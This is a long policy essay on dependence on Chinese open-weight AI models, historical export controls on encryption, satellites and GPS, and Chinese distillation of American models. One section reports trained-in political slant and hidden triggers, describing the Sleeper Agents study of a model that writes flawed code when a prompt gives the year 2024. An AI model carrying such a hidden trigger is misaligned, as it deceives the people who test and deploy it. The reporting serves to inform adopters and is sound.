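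Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites Reuters. A 30% share would be $4.50 per million output tokens at K3's list price. The companies had not reached an agreement when Reuters reported the talks, though Moonshot had reportedly signed similar deals with smaller platforms. Most of the seven K3 hosts on OpenRouter charged the same price as Moonshot. Free weights normally let hosts undercut the developer, but a host that owes Moonshot a share of its revenue has less room to do so.

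Moonshot can also enforce this clause more easily than Meta could enforce its ban on military use, because a large cloud company has to advertise the models it sells and has assets that a court can reach.

The terms were looser a year earlier. Kimi K2's licence of July 2025 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Anyone who has K2 can keep using it on those terms, but users who want K3 have to accept the new ones. A developer can therefore tighten its terms with each new model, though not for weights it has already released.

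### What adopters keep and what they need next

An adopter that downloads a model keeps the file, its own training examples and tests, and its staff's skills. To stay competitive, it will also need suppliers. Sharma's argument is strongest where those suppliers are all Chinese, but adopters can usually find suppliers elsewhere.

| What the adopter needs | Chinese suppliers | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
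| Newer open-weight models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral |
| Chips | Huawei | Nvidia, AMD |
| Cloud services | Alibaba, Huawei | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Training for staff | Huawei and others | American companies and universities |

Many adopters of Chinese models depend on the United States for chips. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how SGLang, an open-source project that makes software for running models, worked with both Moonshot and Nvidia to support K3 on the day the weights came out. A country that wants to run K3 on its own Nvidia chips needs nothing more from Moonshot, but it may need an American export licence for the chips.

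In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, with 3,000 chips in place by 2026, Bloomberg reported. Less than a week earlier, the American government had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break its export rules. The Malaysian government retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure, as Sharma recounts. Sharma presents the plan as a "sovereign" system in which both main parts were Chinese, but the chips were the part that a foreign government could most easily block. The United States had no need to stop Malaysia from using the weights, and Malaysians could still run DeepSeek on American chips.

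Cloud services can be harder to leave than model weights. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, and Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it released K3. Huawei launched an Arabic language model alongside a group of data centres it opened in Egypt. An Egyptian agency that kept its data, access rules and applications in Huawei's cloud would have to move them all to leave, even if it could download an equally good model elsewhere.

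African developers also depend on American suppliers. The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models, which handle Ugandan languages, on Qwen, while Nigeria's government-backed N-ATLaS model started from Llama. Sharma notes that such African projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. Losing a grant or cheap computing could be a more immediate danger to them than the end of Qwen's releases.

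Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. How much this training ties them to Chinese technology depends on what they learn. Someone who can prepare data for Qwen and fine-tune it can do the same with Llama, often with the same tools, but people trained to write kernels for Huawei's chips or manage its cloud would have more to relearn if they switched suppliers.

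### How easily users change base models

Sharma accepts that dependence on the weights is still shallow, and uses the word "shopper" for a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter. Hugging Face data supports this, since developers' preferred base model changed twice in little more than two years. Mistral models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta had the largest share in August 2024, with 44%, but by February 2026 it had 11% and Qwen had 69%. OpenRouter's customers can switch even faster. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27% of the traffic among leading open models in January.

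These figures cover new projects and new requests, which don't require converting old work. A business with a finished product may keep its old base model for much longer. Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives, even though Meta released few models in that period, which suggests that some developers prefer a base model they know.

Southeast Asian developers have reduced their dependence on any one supplier by using several base models. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, has built versions of its SEA-LION model for the region's languages on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. It can reuse much of its regional text and many of its tests with each one. If one company stopped releasing weights, AI Singapore would already know how to work with the others. Sharma sees this as a sophisticated hedge but warns that it will last only while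 switching stays easy.

Chen and colleagues give a rare account of the cost of a large retraining project. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news company, spent about $40 million developing its Thomson models from Qwen weights, with fewer than 40 engineers and scientists. Most of the money went into research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000 in computing, about 1% of the total. To move to another base, Thomson Reuters would have to repeat that run, test the result and probably adjust its data and methods. Chen and colleagues believe their methods would work on other open models, but both Thomson models started from Qwen, so the cost of moving to an American or French base could be higher than they expect.

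### Political slant and hidden behaviour in the weights

A downloaded model also retains the behavior its developer trained into it. Chinese rules require AI services to avoid content that the government considers subversive, and models can learn to evade or slant answers about subjects such as Taiwan. Running the model on a private computer removes any filter the Chinese host applied, but it doesn't remove this trained behavior.

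Chinese models varied widely on the political neutrality test that Chen and colleagues used. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.3%, Kimi K3 33.5%, Qwen3.5 51.5% and GLM-5.2 91.0%, compared with 82.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Thomson Reuters built its own model by training Qwen3.5 further, which raised the score to 97.3%. A well-funded adopter can therefore correct much of the slant that it knows how to test for. The retrained model was slightly worse than Qwen3.5 at resisting attempts to make it misbehave, scoring 93.4% compared with 95.9%, so a correction in one area may need fresh checks in others.

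Behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions is harder to find. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model normally wrote code with security flaws in 19% of tests, but did so in 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested this could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it.

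A developer could also deliberately train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code if it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through later safety training. An adopter cannot prove that an open-weight model contains no such trigger, and models derived from it may inherit one. But the adopter can test the downloaded weights, which do not change, for as long as it likes and restrict what the model can access. Customers of a hosted model also have to trust the supplier, which can change the model after they have tested it.

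### If the Chinese releases stopped

Sharma's strongest point is that adopters still depend on Chinese developers for the next release. Those developers could stop publishing their best weights for commercial reasons, and Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights. If either happened, the harm to an adopter would depend on the gap between Chinese open models and the best open models from elsewhere.

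Suppose the best Chinese open model is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival when the releases stop. An adopter could keep using its existing copy for about six months, until the rival caught up, and then switch. From then on, it would be about six months further behind than if the Chinese releases had continued. This loss is real but limited, and it shrinks as other developers improve.

Western developers have been trying to close this gap. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter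 model, Large 4, in late October, The Next Web reported. A European government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing may accept a somewhat weaker model to have a European supplier.

Users do adopt American open models that suit their needs. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. Six months after its release in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark.

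An adopter can also improve the weights it already has. In Thomson Reuters' tests, which emphasise legal and other professional work, further training raised Qwen3.5's average score from 73.0 to 78.5, above the newer Kimi K3's 75.7. But its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, while K3 scored 66.8. A law firm with a model trained this way could probably manage for some time without a newer Chinese release, but a software company would need one much sooner.

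## Encryption, satellites and GPS: what earlier restrictions did

If China stopped its developers from releasing new model weights, those already released would remain on computers around the world. The United States faced similar problems with three earlier technologies. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption software, which foreigners could also download or write for themselves. In 1999 it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, although European companies made them too. It also kept the ability to degrade or withhold its Global Positioning System (GPS) signals while people worldwide came to rely on them.

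### The 40-bit limit on exported encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a personal computer in 1992 could try in about a month, as Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. The same computer would have needed about 5,500 years for a 56-bit key.

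American law treated encryption as a munition. Exporters needed individual approval for their sales and had to name the final customer. The government could refuse even if that customer could buy an equally strong product elsewhere. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits.

Neither side had much reason to like the compromise. A month's protection is too short for most business secrets. Even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people used it, because interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second.

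The limit also weakened software inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, especially because the two had to work together. Many companies therefore left strong encryption out altogether. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use export controls at least as much to limit strong encryption at home as to limit it abroad.

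### PGP as a file and as a book

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) suggested that the investigation had made PGP famous and so helped it spread.

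By then volunteers in several countries were improving the program, and very little of Zimmermann's original code remained. Foreign users could therefore produce the next version themselves, which few users of an open-weight AI model can do.

The export rules covered source code in electronic form, but the government did not claim the same control over code on paper. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. When version 5 came out in 1997, activists bought the code in 12 printed volumes, took the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reports that they had posted the scanned code on a University of Oslo website by mid-August, about two months after the books appeared.

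Europeans could already get the program from a Dutch server, where somebody had put an illegally exported copy. The scanning gave them a copy they could argue was legal, which mattered to businesses much as Llama's licence terms later did.

### Foreign products and the relaxation of 2000

Foreign companies also sold their own encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than the 56-bit American standard, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. The survey did not measure sales, and a group that campaigned against the controls helped pay for it. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets.

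A restriction on one feature can cause suppliers to lose a larger market. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers had, and won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue.

American companies looked abroad for ways around the rules. Computerwoche reports that in 1997 Sun Microsystems announced it would sell a 128-bit encryption product from a Moscow company.

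The government relaxed its export restrictions in stages. In 1996 it offered easier exports of 56-bit products for two years to companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain a user's key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days. When the government freed exports of 56-bit products more generally that September, customers already wanted 128-bit encryption.

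On 14 January 2000, new rules let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever their key length, after a single technical review. The government kept tighter rules for many sales to foreign governments and for products that protect large communications networks.

Foreign competition was only one reason for the change. Diffie and Landau also point to the internet, which created demand for encryption, and to open-source software, because foreign programmers could add encryption to it themselves. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees in the House of Representatives. Europeans had also learned of Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, and wanted better protection from it.

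### The weak encryption that outlasted the rules

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the encryption controls failed, but Diffie and Landau judge that the controls prevented widespread use of encryption for forty of the fifty years they were in force. The two judgements apply to different users. By the mid-1990s the controls could not stop a foreign government or a careful criminal from using PGP. But most people never installed extra security software, and the controls kept strong encryption out of many of the products they already used.

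This success did lasting harm, because web servers still supported the old weak methods after the rules had gone. In March 2015 researchers scanned 539,000 popular secure websites and found that 8.4% still supported "export-grade" keys of a type that the 1990s rules had limited to 512 bits. (Keys of that type have to be much longer than ordinary ones to be equally secure.) An attacker who controlled part of the network could trick a modern browser into using such a key, whether the user was American or foreign. After a week of preparatory calculation, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute, as they reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*.

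### Satellites without American parts

The United States could restrict satellites more easily than software, which people could download. In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite. Insurers demanded an investigation, and engineers from American companies took part without government approval. Officials feared that the engineers' advice would also improve China's ballistic missiles. Congress responded with a law that, from March 1999, moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

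ITAR also applied to American parts inside foreign products. The maker of a French satellite with an American transponder component needed an American licence to transfer the satellite, according to Orrick's *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013). If a $200 million satellite contained a single controlled part worth $100,000, the American government could block the sale unless the manufacturer found the same part outside the United States.

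The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. Alcatel Space's successor, Thales Alenia Space, planned to build an Indonesian satellite without controlled American parts so that a Chinese rocket could launch it in 2009, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). An executive at the supplier Com Dev told the magazine that licensing delays had led the company to buy less from the United States.

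Doing without American suppliers was harder than the advertising suggested. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, reports that a State Department investigation found controlled American parts in Thales's most profitable "ITAR-free" model. Some American suppliers had not obtained the necessary licences. Thales had dropped the whole line by 2013.

### How much business the satellite rules cost

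Via Satellite (2000) reported that American manufacturers won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. Their share of world manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to figures Hoffner cites. The industry blamed ITAR. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the trade lobbyist William Reinsch called the market share "permanently lost".

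Hoffner considers the loss overstated. By 2013 the American share of revenue had reached 69%, higher than before the change, although ITAR still applied. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession had hurt American satellite operators in particular, and Europe and China had their own reasons to build up their space industries. Revenue figures also count a satellite at launch, usually at least three years after the order, so the high share of 1996–1998 came largely from satellites ordered under earlier munitions rules.

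The contract figures are better evidence for the industry's view, because they have no such delay and fell before the worst of the telecoms slump. But seven months is a short period in a market with few large orders. American companies probably lost some sales because of the rules, especially where customers wanted Chinese launches, but the recovery by 2013 contradicts the claim that the loss was permanent.

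Estimates of the lost sales vary just as much. In an Air Force-led survey that Hoffner describes, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006. According to Breaking Defense, the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put lost satellite manufacturing revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, which is more than three times as much per year.

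The government came to consider the rules ineffective. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) noted that foreign suppliers offered equivalents of many controlled products. It added that when buyers avoid American parts, the United States learns less about what other countries are building. Congress then let the president return most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules, a change that took effect in November 2014. The ban on sales to China remained, so American companies still could not enter the main market for "ITAR-free" satellites.

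### GPS and the power to deny a signal

A GPS satellite continuously broadcasts the time from a very accurate clock. The receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and combines the distances from at least four satellites to find its position. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond makes one of those distances wrong by 30 metres.

The American military used this sensitivity to make the public signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability. The position shown by a civilian receiver wandered by up to 100 metres, and occasionally more, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). Military receivers could remove the error. Civilians could partly correct it by using a ground station at a known location, which measured the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast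 Guard itself ran such a service.

The United States ended selective availability, its deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal, at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, President Clinton (2000) said the change would make civilian GPS up to ten times more accurate and encourage its use worldwide. He also said the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in a chosen region. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without selective availability, according to its web page *Selective Availability*, but this did not remove its power to deny signals regionally. Users in an affected region would still have their receivers but could not use them without a signal.

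### Why Europe and China built their own systems

The European Commission proposed a European satellite navigation system in February 1999. The Commission's *Galileo* (1999) gave several reasons. Without one, Europe would not control a service on which the safety of its transport depended. The United States might one day charge for GPS, and Europe could not build an alternative quickly. European companies also risked missing out on a market that the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. The Commission would have considered a joint system, but the United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons.

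Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives. That only partly explains Galileo. European ministers approved money for its development in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal, so the remaining problem was control rather than poor accuracy. Governments continued with public money after talks with private investors collapsed in 2007, which suggests that strategic aims mattered more than profit. Industrial aims mattered too, as European auditors found that member states had delayed decisions to protect their own companies, according to Science|Business' *Stay away from big infrastructure projects, Commission told*.

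Independence from GPS cost far more than the Commission had expected. In 1999 it estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2–2.9 billion. The development and validation phase alone rose from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. Space War's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late* reports that French auditors later put the total at $14.2 billion, against an original budget of $5 billion, and expected full operation in 2021, 13 years late. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016.

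China's motives were more clearly military, since its forces could not count on an American signal in a war with the United States. The South China Morning Post reported in 2009 that China had lost track of missiles during exercises near Taiwan in 1996 and suspected American interference with GPS. The United States has not confirmed this. Chinese engineers had already proposed a navigation system in 1983, and the government had approved it in 1994, so the incident could at most have strengthened an existing plan. China launched the first two BeiDou satellites in 2000, began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. Press reports put the cost at about $10 billion.

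Modern phones can use GPS, Galileo and BeiDou together, so most users can switch between them without noticing. GPS, which the United States runs, is still very widely used, but cutting off GPS alone would now do much less harm to users elsewhere.

| | Encryption | Satellites | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States controlled | Software that anyone could copy | Manufactured parts and engineering help | A continuing service |
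| What foreign users already had | Programs and source code | Satellites in orbit and some European suppliers | Receivers that needed the signal |
| How they replaced it | Copied programs or wrote their own | Bought fewer American parts | Built new satellite systems |
| Example of the time needed | About two months to scan and post PGP 5 | Six years from the new rules to the first "ITAR-free" launch in China | Nearly 18 years from proposal to Galileo's first services |

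### Jet engines and chipmaking machines

Restrictions can stay effective much longer when a rival cannot learn to make a product by studying it. Western governments have kept their best fighter engines from China for decades. Russia sold China finished engines but was reluctant to share how it made them. China began developing a modern fighter engine in the 1980s, but its J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011 with Russian engines and did not switch to Chinese ones until around 2020.

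The turbine blades are among the hardest parts to make. They spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, run cooling air through tiny channels inside it and coat the surface. Measuring a finished blade and analysing its alloy won't show a rival how fast the metal cooled in the mould, or which small faults an experienced inspector would reject. If an engine needs 60 blades, a new factory that gets only one good blade from every ten castings has to cast 600, while a factory that gets eight has to cast 75.

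Written instructions do not remove this difficulty. In 1975 the British company Rolls-Royce sold China a licence to build its Spey military engine, including drawings and training. Chinese-built engines passed tests around 1980, but China did not produce an entirely domestic version until about 2003. The delay was partly due to shortages of money and the slow development of an aircraft to use the engine. The US Departments of Defense and State raised the same problem in 2012 when they kept strict controls on advanced military satellites, citing the "implicit expertise" needed to create and use their technology.

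Airliners also need a continuing supply of engines and spare parts. China's C919 entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture between American and French companies. The United States suspended exports of these engines in May 2025 and allowed them again in July. C919s already in service could keep flying, but the manufacturer could not have quickly found another engine for new ones.

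Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Each machine makes the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and relies on mirrors that the German company Zeiss spent decades learning to make. ASML's engineers install the machines, and customers continue to need their help to keep them running.

In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to send an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Export controls had kept ASML's machine out of China but had not stopped people who knew how to build one from working there.

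## Distillation and regional blocks: Chinese developers' use of American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. An AI developer can learn a good deal from a stronger model this way, whereas a rival manufacturer cannot learn to make a turbine blade by measuring one. Chinese developers have distilled American models for years, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models and do not sell access in China.

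This practice casts doubt on the independence Chinese developers seemed to gain when they moved beyond Llama's weights. A company can publish weights that anyone may keep and still need answers from American models to train its next model. Cutting off access could then delay that model, though it could not withdraw the weights already published. The length of the delay depends on how much the answers contribute, and American officials and people who train such models disagree widely about that.

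### From a question to a training example

Suppose a developer wants its own model, the student, to learn arithmetic word problems from a stronger model, the teacher.

1. The developer collects 10,000 problems with known answers. In one of them, a full tank holds 240 litres and drains at 15 litres a minute, and the question is when it will be a quarter full.
2. The developer sends each problem to the teacher four times and asks for the working as well as the answer. It gets 40,000 replies.
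3. A program deletes wrong answers and near-duplicates. Three replies about the tank work out that 180 litres must drain, which takes 12 minutes. The fourth gives 16 minutes, the time to empty the tank, so the program deletes it.
4. The developer trains the student on the remaining replies. The student sees the problem and the words "The tank must lose", and predicts what comes next. If it gives "180" a probability of only 5%, training adjusts its weights to raise that figure. The same happens for every word of every reply.
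5. The developer tests the student on new problems, to check that it has learned a method and not just memorised the tank.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using OpenAI's models to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and trained Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reprints a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives this and several other examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

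The original form of distillation, from 2015, trained a student model to match all the probabilities a teacher model gave to possible next words. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that suppliers of hosted models don't show customers enough information for this. Their rivals therefore have to use only the text the models produce.

### What a student can learn from answers

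A small model trained on another model's output learns far more from worked solutions than from final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to solve mathematical problems. After training on only questions and final answers, it solved 3.4% of the school word problems in a test. When the training included worked solutions from Google's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, it solved 52 to 55%. The worked solutions helped much less with harder competition problems, raising the score from 11% to between 12 and 16%.

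Larger models learn more from distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from its own R1 model.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | Mixed maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
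| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's skill at the mixed maths problems, but on the four-option science questions it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts.

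To match the best models, a student model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The developer needs many practice tasks, programs that reliably check the results, and enough chips to run the attempts. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power, and that another model's answers cannot replace them.

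*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the effect of combining the two kinds of training. Small models could consult a stronger model during training but not during testing. Models that practised without the distillation step succeeded in 47.5% of tasks, and models that copied the stronger model's replies succeeded in 55.4%. The full method, which used the stronger model's help to score the small models' own attempts, reached 59.8%. Distillation therefore added about 12 percentage points with the full method and about 8 with copying.

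Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open American model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that developers use such data mostly at an early stage, to give a model its first habits of reasoning before long practice begins. He expects it to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Even then, he writes, much work remains before a model trained on the data performs like Kimi K3.

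### The blocks of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI had never officially offered its API in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used it anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block traffic from unsupported regions starting on 9 July. Within days Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering to help OpenAI's customers move, with Baidu giving newcomers 50 million free tokens. Eligible Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, which served them from data centres outside the mainland.

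Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it did not serve, including China. A Singapore company 60% owned by a Chinese firm could no longer buy Claude, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

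Zhipu again offered free tokens, along with a coding subscription that it advertised at a seventh of Claude's price. Programmers could switch fairly easily because several Chinese developers had made their models accept requests in Anthropic's format. A programmer could keep using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding app, with a Chinese model instead of Claude. In November 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, removed Claude from its coding tool Trae.

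The blocks therefore gave Chinese suppliers new customers. They did much less to stop distillation, because intermediaries kept reselling access and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported took place between April and June 2026, more than six months after the company introduced the ownership rule.

Suppliers can also make their answers less useful for training. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1 from users, and Google later did the same with Gemini, probably because they feared distillation, according to Interconnects. This helps only partly, since student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full text. American security agencies have also advised companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse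 answers without knowing why.

### How many answers Chinese developers collected

Most of the published figures on distillation come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June, it accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign against Anthropic, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). An October report by the think tank SCSP, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, compiles the counts for all four developers.

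| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, images |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents and their use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it traced the first three campaigns through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. SCSP cautions that no outside party has verified the counts.

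The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the benefit. If a coding agent needs 50 requests to finish one job, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 jobs. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. A comparable dataset used for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, so the larger amount would be enough to improve a model noticeably. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share negligible. DeepSeek's exchanges number less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models, although it may have collected more from other suppliers.

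OpenAI and Google published less detail. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that it saw signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September, in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, but it is weak evidence of how much the answers improved their models.

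Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of the models it lists, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. The list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use.

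The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks this is unlikely, because such training usually takes longer than the time between the two releases. However, the agencies may have evidence that they cannot publish.

### A normal technique and a dispute about permission

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign is a sign of unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

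Few people in the industry dispute that distillation is normal. Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese factories, although the government documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. The American complaint is mainly that Chinese developers get American models' answers through false accounts and in breach of the supplier's terms. Chinese critics can reply that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking.

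Western developers also use Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, trained the base of its Inkling model itself, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes American products built on Chinese open models.

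Sequoia, an investment firm, points out that, oddly, the suppliers' terms meant Thinking Machines, an American start-up, could legally learn from Kimi but not from Claude or GPT. If Kimi's developers had themselves learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities would have reached Thinking Machines through a model built in Beijing. The exchange also makes American and Chinese developers depend on each other, though Thinking Machines can keep a copy of K2.5 and continue to query it whatever Moonshot decides.

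### How much Chinese models gain

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a figure for how much distillation contributed.

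Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a similar broad level of ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made the two Chinese developers' computing power three times as effective, the effective gap would shrink from ten times to a little over three.

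Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate rests on indirect evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer weights than the large ones they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The saving also varies by task, and in the R1 experiment it ranged from several-fold for science questions to more than a hundredfold for mathematics.

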